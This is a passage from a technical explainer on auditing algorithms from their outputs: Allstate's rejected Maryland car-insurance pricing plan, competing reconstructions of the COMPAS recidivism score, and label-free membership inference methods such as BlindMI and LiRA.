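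$$\max_{p_1,\dots,p_n} \sum_i v_i\, r_i(p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = \sum_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is customer $i$'s current price, $p_i$ the new price, $v_i$ the number of vehicles, and $r_i(p_i)$ the predicted chance that the customer stays if charged the new price. Each new price also had to lie between the current and indicated prices and within 20% of the current one.

This procedure can assign large price rises to expensive policies even if their owners are no more loyal than anyone else. Suppose a 20% rise drives away one customer in ten, whatever the policy costs, and everyone has one car. Raising the first man's price by 20% brings in about $520 at an expected loss of 0.1 customers. To bring in the same amount from people like the second man, Allstate would have to raise prices by 20% for more than three of them, at an expected loss of over 0.3 customers.

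The Maryland prices don't fit the Colorado description exactly. The discounts averaged $2.46 across 48,700 customers, or about $120,000 in total. The large increases alone came to at least $327,000, since each of the 1,831 customers who got them paid at least $1,883.97 and had a rise of at least 9.5%. Total premiums would therefore have gone up, so Maryland must have had a different revenue target or procedure.

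In a letter to Georgia's regulator, Allstate (2019) denied seeking the largest rise each customer would tolerate and wrote that it tried to maximise retention across all its customers together. But in the Louisiana letter, Allstate had acknowledged that if two customers were both due a rise, the one less likely to leave might get the bigger one. The two statements are compatible, because a company that wants to lose as few customers as possible will give the larger rises to those it expects to stay.

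### Overcharged by whose estimate?

The indicated price is the company's own view of what each output should have been, which Chicago's table lacked. An auditor can compare the proposed prices with it without seeing any claims. By that standard, Allstate would have overcharged mostly customers who were due discounts. One customer paid $6,149.75 against an indicated price of $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to take off $5.83. According to The Markup, the missing discounts came to more than $10.5 million over the first six months.

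Customers with large rises are in a different position. The first 32-year-old man would still have paid about $45 less than his indicated price. His complaint is that the second man's price would have moved much less of the way towards its indicated level.

All of this assumes the indicated prices are correct. Allstate said the new model reflected risk more accurately than the old one, but checking that would require data on the customers' later claims. If the old model was more accurate, the people due discounts were not overpaying. Testing the retention models would also require records of who stayed and who left after a price change.

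The journalists also compared groups of customers and found that men, people aged 41 to 62 and people in areas that were at least 75% "nonwhite" were over-represented among those with large increases. The racial comparison describes neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and the table can't show whether differences in risk justified any of the gaps. The middle-aged group also had the highest median current price, which probably explains much of its share.

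### The regulator, the company and the courts

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014. In the denial letter, which The Markup obtained, a state official wrote that Allstate's limits on price rises did not treat customers with "like insuring or risk characteristics equally". Public records list the filing as "withdrawn", but a spokesperson for the regulator said Allstate withdrew it only after receiving the denial. The following February, Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved its new model and adjustment system. Sankin (2019) wrote in a public records request, *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, that Maryland approved a later Allstate filing, from 2016, after significant modification.

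Allstate told the journalists that its plans comply with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption". The company called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because it was about "a rating plan that was never used". The journalists had sent Allstate their findings and code beforehand, and the company raised no specific objection to the statistics.

A separate 2015 lawsuit in California accused Allstate of charging more to customers who were unlikely to leave. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* describes evidence that went far beyond a table of prices, including internal documents and employees' testimony reviewed by a state actuary. An actuary working for a consumer group put the overcharge at about $1 billion, and Allstate denied the allegations. In May 2024, a federal court approved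 a $25 million settlement covering more than 1.2 million policyholders, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), an announcement by the customers' lawyers, Tycko & Zavareei. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using any form of "price optimization" for car insurance in the state.

Texas customers sued Allstate in April 2020 and cited the Maryland analysis, as The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret "Suckers List"* (2020) reported. Allstate argued in part that the customers had not identified anyone of the same class and "essentially the same hazard" who paid a different price. Any auditor would struggle to find such a person under Allstate's definition of risk, since Allstate had told Colorado that it had yet to find two policies in any state with identical risk characteristics. In March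 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *Shannon v. The Allstate Corporation* (2026) upheld judgment for the company without settling that point or deciding whether the prices were fair. It did so because Allstate had filed its rates with the Texas regulator, and customers generally can't challenge filed rates in court.

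## COMPAS: two reconstructions that disagree about race

COMPAS is a score that American courts, jails and probation offices use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The dispute over COMPAS centres on missing columns, which also limited what the Allstate prices could show. Several teams fitted models to the same public table of COMPAS scores. Two found that Black defendants got higher scores than the other columns explained. Another removed the effect of age by a different method and found that race then made little difference.

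### What goes into the score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from 1998. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. The score is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) evaluates it at a jail in New Mexico.

The questionnaire behind COMPAS has 137 items, ranging from past arrests to how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software produces two main risk scores, one for any new crime (the general score) and one for violent crime. Each starts as a raw score that can take any value, which the software ranks against a reference group and reports as a number from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the reference data came from more than 30,000 assessments across the United States in 2004 and 2005.

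Northpointe keeps the formula secret, but a later edition of the guide outlines the violent score as a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work and education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The last three terms are subscales, each of which combines the answers to several questions in a way Northpointe has not published. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, list 26 questionnaire items behind the violent score's subscales and 26 behind the general score's, with some overlap, and together the two scores use at most 40 of the 137 items. equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* put the number of inputs at six, which is close to the five in the formula if each subscale counts once. The guide does not list race among the inputs.

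The scores became public through ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation. It made a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and birth date to court records, which showed who was later charged with a new crime. In a random check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

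These are probably not the people Northpointe trained on, because the 2012 guide already describes both risk scores. That matters little for a surrogate, since the formula treats every row the same way, but the missing columns matter much more. Even after adding probation records, Rudin and colleagues had only 11 of the 26 items used for the violent score and 4 of the 26 used for the general score, with none of the questions about work, schooling or drug use.

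### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) is best known for comparing error rates by race, but it also contains a surrogate. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no result as a weighted sum, to 6,172 defendants. The result to predict was whether a defendant's general score was medium or high (5 to 10) rather than low:

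$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,\text{Black} + 1.308\,\text{under 25} - 1.356\,\text{over 45} + 0.269\,\text{priors} + 0.686\,\text{reoffended} + \dots$$

"Priors" is the number of previous offences, and the other terms are 1 if true and 0 if not. The dots stand for the terms for sex, the seriousness of the charge and other racial groups.

ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after these controls. A similar regression for the violent score gave 77%. Both percentages depend on which defendants one compares. The 45% matches the increase for the regression's baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge who had no priors and did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For a man under 25 with five priors, the same coefficient raises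 the chance from about 76% to 83%, a relative increase of only 10%.

The control for reoffending is odd, because when the county calculated the score, nobody could have known whether the defendant would reoffend. An auditor without outcomes would have to leave this control out. ProPublica used it to allow for the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants. When Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring that difference, ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the analysis had accounted for it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in the files ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years, so the control is open to doubt.

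The race coefficient is easy to reproduce, but Rudin and colleagues dispute what it means. When they reran the regression on their own version of the data, they got 0.521 instead of 0.477.

### What the mimic found

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted one additive model to the COMPAS scores and another to the outcomes, as they had done for Chicago. The two models agreed closely on the number of priors, and they also agreed on age between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the model of the scores gave low risk, while the outcome model gave the highest risk of any age. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so there is little evidence for either curve there.

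The mimic rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes might themselves reflect discrimination. The mimic also rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. In its regression, ProPublica had similarly found that women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score.

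The mimic was a poor copy of COMPAS. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9. A random forest did no better than the mimic, although it did in Chicago, where the data also included every input the police had named. Most of the COMPAS inputs were missing, which makes a race curve that isn't flat much harder to interpret.

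### How a visible column stands in for a missing one

Rudin and colleagues argue that none of these surrogates is a valid account of the formula. A surrogate can be fitted only to the columns the auditor has. If young people tend to give riskier answers to questions the auditor can't see, the surrogate will attribute the effect of those answers to age, and the true effect of age may be quite different.

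An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a score is 6 points, minus 0.05 for each year of age, plus 2 if the person is out of work. The auditor sees age and the score but not employment:

| Age | Out of work | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 of 4 | 5, 7, 7, 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 40 | 1 of 4 | 4, 4, 4, 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

A surrogate fitted to age alone predicts the average score at each age exactly. Those averages fall by 2 points over 20 years, so the surrogate's estimate of the effect of age is −0.10 points a year, twice the true effect. The auditor could not detect this error from the averages.

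In general, if the true score is $a + bx + cu$, where $x$ is visible and $u$ is not, a linear surrogate fitted to $x$ alone finds the slope

$$b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The second term is the error, which here is 2 × (−0.025), or −0.05. Adding rows doesn't shrink it. It disappears only if the missing input has no effect on the score or no linear relation to age. The same arithmetic applies when $x$ is race, so a score that never uses race could get a large race coefficient because it uses employment.

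In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) reconstructed the violent score from the Broward data. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the score, and adding age to all their other variables raised the share explained by 48 percentage points. They concede that age's share might have been smaller if they had known who had a job, but they think this hardly matters, because young people get much higher scores whether the formula penalises youth directly or through unemployment. That is a fair answer for an auditor who wants to know who gets high scores, but it doesn't help one who wants to know how the formula uses a person's age or race.

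### Reading age off the lowest scores

The table above also shows the correct effect of age. The lowest scores at ages 20 and 40 are 5 and 4. The people who got them had nothing added for unemployment, so the difference is due to age alone, a fall of 0.05 a year. Rudin and colleagues applied this idea to COMPAS.

In the guide's formula, only the two age terms lower the score. At any given age, then, the lowest possible score belongs to someone first arrested at that age who has nothing against them on any subscale. If the data include such a person at every age, the lowest scores trace the effect of age, whatever the unseen answers were for everybody else. The argument rests on four assumptions:

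- For most ages, the data include someone first arrested at that age with the lowest possible value on every subscale.
- The raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each age variable and each subscale.
- The subscale terms are never negative.
- At each age, the lowest score goes to someone whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscale terms are all zero.

Rudin and colleagues could check the first assumption only for the subscales whose items they had. At many ages, several people, in one case seven, had exactly the same lowest raw score. This supports the assumption for the other subscales, because such ties would be unlikely if these people had answered the unseen questions differently. To test whether young ages had lower minimums simply because the data included more young people, the team repeated the analysis with at most 150 people of each age. The curve barely changed.

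If the formula were linear in age, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. They lay on a curve. Rudin and colleagues discarded fewer than ten people per score whose recorded ages looked wrong, then fitted connected straight segments to 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent score:

| Score | Age range | Effect of age $a$, in raw points |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | $-0.056a - 0.181$ |
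| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | $-0.033a - 0.961$ |
| General | over 49.82 | $-0.021a - 1.534$ |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | $-0.205a + 1.815$ |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | $-0.070a - 1.114$ |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | $-0.040a - 2.151$ |
| Violent | over 47.91 | $-0.026a - 2.865$ |

Each extra year of age lowers the violent score by 0.205 points for a teenager but by an eighth as much for someone over 48. On these curves, 18-year-olds get the most points of any age, whereas Tan and colleagues' mimic assigned them low risk. Missing inputs or the small number of teenagers could explain the conflict.

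The method uses no outcomes, so it is one of the few in this dispute that would work on a prediction table. It needs raw scores, because on a 10-point scale hundreds of people would share the lowest value. It also requires knowledge of which inputs can lower the score, which here came from Northpointe's guide. It can fail badly. If all four 20-year-olds in the invented example were out of work, the lowest scores would be 7 and 4, and the auditor would put the effect of age at −0.15 a year. That is three times the true figure and further off than the ordinary surrogate's −0.125.

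### What was left for race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from the criminal history columns. They did this with and without race, using a linear model and three flexible methods. They expected the unseen questions about work, education and drug use to be highly correlated with race. If those questions mattered a lot to the score, race should have stood in for them and made the predictions noticeably better. The typical errors, in raw points, were:

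| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. For every model that used race, they had found another that was almost as accurate without it.

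"Weakly" seems right, but the table doesn't support "not at all", because adding race reduced the error by 2% to 3% in all eight comparisons. A small change in average error can also go with a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose half the defendants were Black and race was unrelated to the other columns. A constant gap of $g$ points between the groups would then add $g^2/4$ to the squared error of a model without race. For the linear model of the general score, $0.573^2 - 0.562^2$ is about 0.0125, so $g$ is about 0.22 points. Under the fitted curve, being four years younger makes the same difference for a defendant under 33. Some of the improvement may be noise, and it doesn't show that race is an input to COMPAS.

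Their criticism of ProPublica's age groups is stronger. ProPublica's regression treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. The median Black defendant in Broward was 27 and the median white defendant was 33, and the fitted curve gives a 27-year-old about 0.34 more raw points than a 33-year-old on the general score. ProPublica's age variable can't capture that difference, so the race coefficient probably picked up some of it. Stevenson and Slobogin's results are consistent with this. They gave each year of age its own coefficient, which lets the effect of age take any shape, and adding race then explained at most 5 percentage points more of the variation in the violent score.

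The missing-input objection has less force against the comparison in *Distill-and-Compare*, because the mimic and the outcome model lack the same columns and race can stand in for unemployment in both. If COMPAS gives unemployment about the weight that the outcomes justify, the resulting errors roughly cancel when the auditor subtracts one curve from the other. If COMPAS gives it too much weight, the remaining gap is a real overstatement of Black defendants' risk, even though it comes through unemployment. Tan and colleagues' finding that the score rated Black defendants too high relative to outcomes is therefore better supported than any claim that the formula itself depends on race. An auditor without outcomes has only the mimic's curve and can't cancel its error this way.

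Rudin and colleagues call their hypotheses unverifiable because only COMPAS's designers know the true formula. They also couldn't explain most of what remained after subtracting the effect of age. Criminal history predicted this remainder surprisingly badly. Their possible explanations include flawed records, subscales they had calculated differently from the county, and heavy reliance by COMPAS on questions they couldn't see.

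If the unseen subscales can only add points, missing inputs can explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violent score of 1. Under that assumption, somebody probably entered his record wrongly or left it out.

### Northpointe's reply

Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to Rudin and colleagues in the same journal. They wrote that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in a practitioners' guide for a technical one, and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They objected that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. They also noted that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges.

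Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied that the informal description was an equation. They took Northpointe's answer as a sign that the company does transform age before weighting it, which would make the curve real. This is the closest any part of the reconstruction has come to outside confirmation, though Northpointe did not explicitly confirm it.

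They replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The lowest scores can't show whether they are right, because the people who have them were first arrested at their current age, so the curve combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest.

When Rudin and colleagues recounted criminal history using arrests, the lowest remainders rose somewhat more clearly with criminal history, so COMPAS may depend on a person's record more than they had first reported. The recount could also shrink the effect attributed to race, because Black defendants in Broward tended to have longer records, and when records are badly measured, some of their effect is attributed to race instead.

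### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues had suspected that inputs were missing and devised a way to test this. Suppose COMPAS uses an input that the auditor can't see, and that input also helps to predict reoffending. For people whose value of that input is unusual, the mimic will then predict the COMPAS score inaccurately, and the outcome model will inaccurately predict the chance of reoffending. The test checks whether the two models' errors are large for the same people.

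For example, four defendants might look identical in the table, though one is out of work and has a score of 8 and the others have scores of 4. The mimic predicts the average, 5, for all four, so its error is 3 points for the first and 1 for each of the others. If the first has a 60% chance of reoffending and the others 20%, the outcome model predicts 30% for everyone. Its average error is 0.54 for the first defendant and 0.38 for the others, so both models have their largest error on the same person.

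The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, with 95% confidence, and close to zero for the three other scores that Tan and colleagues studied. They concluded that ProPublica's data probably lack important inputs, which is consistent with what Northpointe has published about the questionnaire.

A low correlation is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. If two of the four defendants were out of work, the mimic would predict 6 and be off by 2 points for everyone, and the test would not detect the missing input. It also can't detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to reoffending, which is the kind a defendant would most want to challenge. A high correlation can have other causes. When ProPublica matched a defendant to the wrong court records, both the priors and the outcome could be wrong, and both models might then fail on that row.

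An auditor with only a prediction table can't run the test, because without outcomes there is no outcome model and no second set of errors. A rougher check is still possible. COMPAS scores come from a computer program, so identical inputs should give identical scores, and a flexible surrogate with every input and enough rows should copy them closely. Tan and colleagues' mimic had an error of 2.1 points when trained on only 1,000 people and 2.0 with their full training data. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only to 1.98. More rows barely helped and more flexible models didn't either, so the most likely explanation is that some columns are missing or wrong. The check can't identify those columns or show whether they are related to race.

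## BlindMI: telling members from non-members without labels

Membership inference is a way to estimate, for each row, whether a model was trained on it, using the model's outputs. This is the main question for an auditor who suspects that a list of training cases has been padded, though for the COMPAS surrogates it hardly mattered whether Northpointe had trained on the Broward defendants.

Most methods also use each row's outcome label. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced BlindMI, which can work without labels, in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons*. One version needs only the score vectors for a fixed set of rows, which is almost exactly what a prediction table contains. But BlindMI works by separating members from non-members, and every row of an honestly reported prediction table is a member.

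### Why models are more confident on training rows

A classifier learns by reducing its loss on the training rows. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class $y$. The loss is zero when the model puts all its probability on the right class, so each round of training pushes the model towards that on the rows it is learning from. Other rows benefit only as far as they resemble the training rows.

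A model's accuracy can be only modestly higher on its training inputs than on new ones even when its loss differs greatly between them. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers got 99.9% of the training images and 93.6% of new images right, but their average loss was 71 times as high on the new images.

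*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) explains that the model's scores on a training row should be close to 1 for the true class and close to 0 for every other class. An auditor who doesn't know the true class can still see whether one of the scores is close to 1.

### What a label adds to a score

Suppose a model sorts patients into three diagnoses and gives one patient the score vector (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The table shows five signals an investigator might compute for this patient under different true diagnoses. All logarithms are natural.

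| Signal | Formula | First diagnosis true | Second diagnosis true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $-\log p_y$ | 0.11 | 2.66 |
| Correctness | does the top class equal $y$? | yes | no |
| Highest probability | $\max_i p_i$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sorted scores | $p$ in descending order | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |

Low loss, a correct prediction, a high top probability and low entropy are all signs of membership. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the classes. It is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 1.10 when three classes get equal shares.

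Only loss and correctness require the label, so only they change between the last two columns. If the second diagnosis is true, the model is confident and wrong. This rarely happens on rows it has memorised, so both signals suggest a non-member. The other three signals can't reveal the mistake. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the model gives a wrong class a probability of 1. The entropy is then zero, so an entropy rule classifies the row as a member.

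How much the label-free signals reveal about membership also depends on what the table records. A loan model with two classes gives only one independent probability per row, so the highest probability, the entropy and the sorted scores all rank the rows in the same order. If the table records only "approve" or "refuse", none of the three can be computed.

### How BlindMI separates two groups

A rule such as "call an input a member if the top probability is above 0.95" needs a threshold, and the right threshold differs from model to model. Investigators often set it with a shadow model, which may behave differently from the model under study. BlindMI avoids both the threshold and the shadow model by comparing groups of outputs from the model under study.

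It keeps each row's three highest scores and measures the distance between two groups of rows, $A$ and $B$:

$$D(A,B)=\left\|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y\in A}\phi(y)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{y\in B}\phi(y)\right\|$$

Here $y$ stands for a row's scores, and $\phi$ maps those scores to a point in a much larger space. The formula measures the distance between the two groups' average points in that space. Hui and colleagues chose a $\phi$ that corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, so two groups with the same average scores can still be far apart if one is more spread out.

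The central step is to move one row from the group under test to a group of non-members and measure the distance between the two groups again. A simplified example uses the difference between average top scores as the distance. Suppose the non-members have top scores of 0.50 and 0.60, and the rows under test have 0.99, 0.97 and 0.55.

| Row moved | Average of rows left under test | Average of non-member group | Distance | Verdict |
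|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.29 | |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 | member |
| 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.08 | member |
| 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 | non-member |

Moving a member mixes the groups and reduces the distance between them, while moving a non-member makes both groups purer and increases it. BlindMI leaves the 0.55 row in the non-member group and starts another pass from the new distance of 0.43. Moving either remaining row would now reduce the distance, so the procedure stops and classifies both as members.

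The main version of BlindMI creates its own group of non-members. An investigator might run an edge-detecting filter over some photographs or add random noise to them. The altered photographs are almost certainly not in the training data, and 20 of them are enough. The investigator needs query access to get the model's outputs for them.

The fixed-set version makes no extra queries. Hui and colleagues intended it for situations such as when an investigator can get outputs only for images from a particular hospital. It first labels the rows with the lowest top scores (1,000 in the tests) as non-members. Some of those labels will be wrong, so it then moves rows between the two groups, in both directions, and keeps every move that increases the distance between them. When no move increases the distance, it labels the group with the higher average confidence as members.

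### Results on eight data sets

The team tested BlindMI on eight data sets, and in each one exactly half of the rows were members. They repeated every test ten times with newly trained models. They judged the attacks by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged rows that are members) and recall $R$ (the share of members flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the results for the fixed-set version without labels. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the share of non-members it wrongly flagged can be calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $R(1-P)/P$.

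| Data set | Classes | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records, income over $50,000) | 2 | 84.2% | 83% | 50.5% | 62.7% |
| EyePACS (retina images) | 5 | 99.3% | 65% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| CH-MNIST (images of colorectal cancer tissue) | 8 | 92.4% | 54% | 63.3% | 75.1% |
| Location (check-ins from phones) | 30 | 99.9% | 40% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
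| Purchase-50 (shopping histories) | 50 | 99.5% | 62% | 61.7% | 76.2% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 100 | 97.6% | 43% | 69.2% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 98.9% | 16% | 86.1% | 92.1% |
| Birds-200 (photographs of birds) | 200 | 98.0% | 6% | 94.5% | 96.2% |

Calling every row a member would give an F1 of 66.7%, since the precision would be 50% and the recall 100%. On Adult, BlindMI scored below that and flagged members and non-members at almost the same rate. Adult is the data set most like a lender's table, with two classes and one record per person.

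The attack worked best on models that had memorised the most. The correctness rule flags a row as a member whenever the model's prediction is right, so the share of non-members it flags equals the model's accuracy on new data. By that measure, the bird models classified nearly all their training photographs correctly but only about 31% of new ones, and few developers would release a classifier that inaccurate. Accuracy on new data was about a third for CIFAR-100 and 77% for Purchase-50.

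Moving rows between the groups improved on the starting guess for those models. On CIFAR-100 it raised F1 from 68.8% to 92.1%, but on Adult it added only 2.5 points.

Labels made a large difference to the older attacks. On Purchase-50, the best of them had an F1 of 59.6% without labels, which is worse than calling everyone a member. With labels, the best was the correctness rule, at 72.1%. Missing labels are a minor problem for BlindMI. Its main version gained at most 2.9 points from having labels, on the retina images. The fixed-set version gained at most 3.4 points, on the hospital stays, and lost slightly on the tissue images.

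### When every row is a member

A set with no non-members is a much bigger problem. Suppose a developer supplies six rows, all from the training data, with top scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.75. The fixed-set version might begin by guessing that the 0.75 row is a non-member. The other five average 0.94, so the distance on the simplified measure is 0.19. Moving the 0.80 row across raises the distance to 0.20, so that row moves too. Any further move would reduce the distance, so the procedure stops and reports four members and two non-members.

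Two of those six verdicts are wrong, and a reader couldn't tell which from the output. The procedure starts with two groups and can't conclude that there is only one. In the eight tests, the less confident group usually contained mostly non-members, because half the rows were non-members. In a prediction table that really contains only training cases, that group consists of the cases that were hardest for the model.

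If the developer had instead handed over records for six people the model had never seen, and the model had given them the same six scores, BlindMI would again report four members and two non-members. The same scores are possible whether or not these people were in the training data, so the scores alone can't show whether any given person was.

An auditor can compare suspected members with people who are certainly not in the training data, such as patients who arrived after training ended. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each suspected member, the method counts how many known non-members look at least as much like members. If four out of 999 do, that person's row gets a value of (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, which is small enough to be suspicious. The method then adjusts these values to keep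 the expected share of false accusations among the flagged rows below a chosen limit. It needs a second data set from the same source as the training data, both to train shadow models and to supply the known non-members.

Finding a comparison group from the same source is hard. Patients who arrived later may be older or sicker, and the model may be less confident about them for that reason alone. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks for this by repeating the comparison with a model that trained on neither group. If the groups still look different, the difference comes from the patients themselves. An auditor with a comparison group can also combine weak evidence across a whole list of records, as data-removal audits do, without deciding whether any single record was in the training data.

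Jebreel and Sánchez don't let their attacker set a threshold using the model's scores on its known training data, because anyone who had those scores would already know who the members are. An auditor who trusts the developer's list of training data is in that position and doesn't need membership inference, while one who doesn't trust the list has no confirmed members or non-members.

### False accusations when members are rare

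Even when the rows include both members and non-members, an F1 score on a test set split evenly between them is weak evidence that any particular row identified as a member was one. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with relying on averages in general using two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can reveal with confidence that anyone was in the training data.

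They found the same problem in a real attack, which treats low loss as a sign of membership. On a CIFAR-10 model, it was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right every time among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classifies as non-members. A very low loss often just means that the image is easy, so the attack is useless for identifying members even though it is good at ruling out non-members.

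Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed judging attacks by their true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). The investigator sets the threshold so that the false-positive rate is, say, 0.1%, and counts the members the attack still finds.

The false-positive rate matters so much because members are usually rare. If $p$ is the share of members in the population, the share of accusations that are correct is

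$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR}+(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a hospital publishes predictions for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The table below applies three pairs of error rates to this group. The first pair is BlindMI's on the Texas hospital stays. The other two are LiRA's on CIFAR-10. LiRA is the attack that Carlini and colleagues built for this standard.

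| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindMI, fixed set (TPR 97.6%, FPR 43%) | 976 | about 43,000 | 2% |
| LiRA, FPR 0.1% (TPR 8.4%) | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| LiRA, FPR 0.001% (TPR 2.2%) | 22 | 1 | 96% |

BlindMI finds nearly all the members, but a person it flags has only a 2% chance of being a member, compared with 1% for someone picked at random. The strictest version of LiRA misses almost 98% of the members, but nearly all of the few people it flags are members.

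BlindMI's real figure could differ, because it classifies each row by comparing it with the others, and its error rates change with the proportion of members. Hui and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with 39 non-members for every member, using generated non-members and outcome labels. Its F1 was 57.5%, roughly twice that of its best rival. If it still identified nearly all the members, about 60% of the rows it flagged as members were non-members. That result is impressive when members are so rare, but CIFAR-100 is one of the two data sets on which BlindMI works best.

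### Confident about everything

Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the three label-free signals: the highest probability, the entropy and the top three scores. They set the thresholds with a shadow model that copied the target's design and training procedure, an advantage most investigators would not have. Across three CIFAR-10 models and one that recognises dog breeds, the attacks wrongly flagged between 39% and 60% of non-members as members.

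This happened because the models were often just as confident about images they had never seen. In the dog data, the non-members that the attacks wrongly flagged had an average top score above 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for those they correctly cleared. The attacks also flagged many pictures of cats, house numbers and random noise. A developer could therefore pad a list with non-members altered until the model gives them high scores, and all of these attacks would count them as members.

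When Hintersdorf and colleagues retrained the dog model with label smoothing, a technique that discourages scores close to 1, the false-positive rates fell to between 24% and 27%. The model revealed more about its training data when its scores reflected its uncertainty more accurately. An attack needs a gap between the model's confidence on members and on non-members, so overconfidence exposes members if it is limited to the training rows but hides them if it extends to all inputs. The result therefore only seems to conflict with the usual finding that overconfident models leak more.

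### LiRA and the difficulty of each row

LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, deals with easy rows by asking how confident a model would have been about this particular row if it had never trained on it. The investigator trains many shadow models, half of them with the row in their training data and half without. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their tests. The attack converts each model's probability $p$ for the row's true class to log-odds, $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follow a bell curve. LiRA fits one bell curve to the models that saw the row and another to those that didn't, and then computes how much better the first explains the real model's value:

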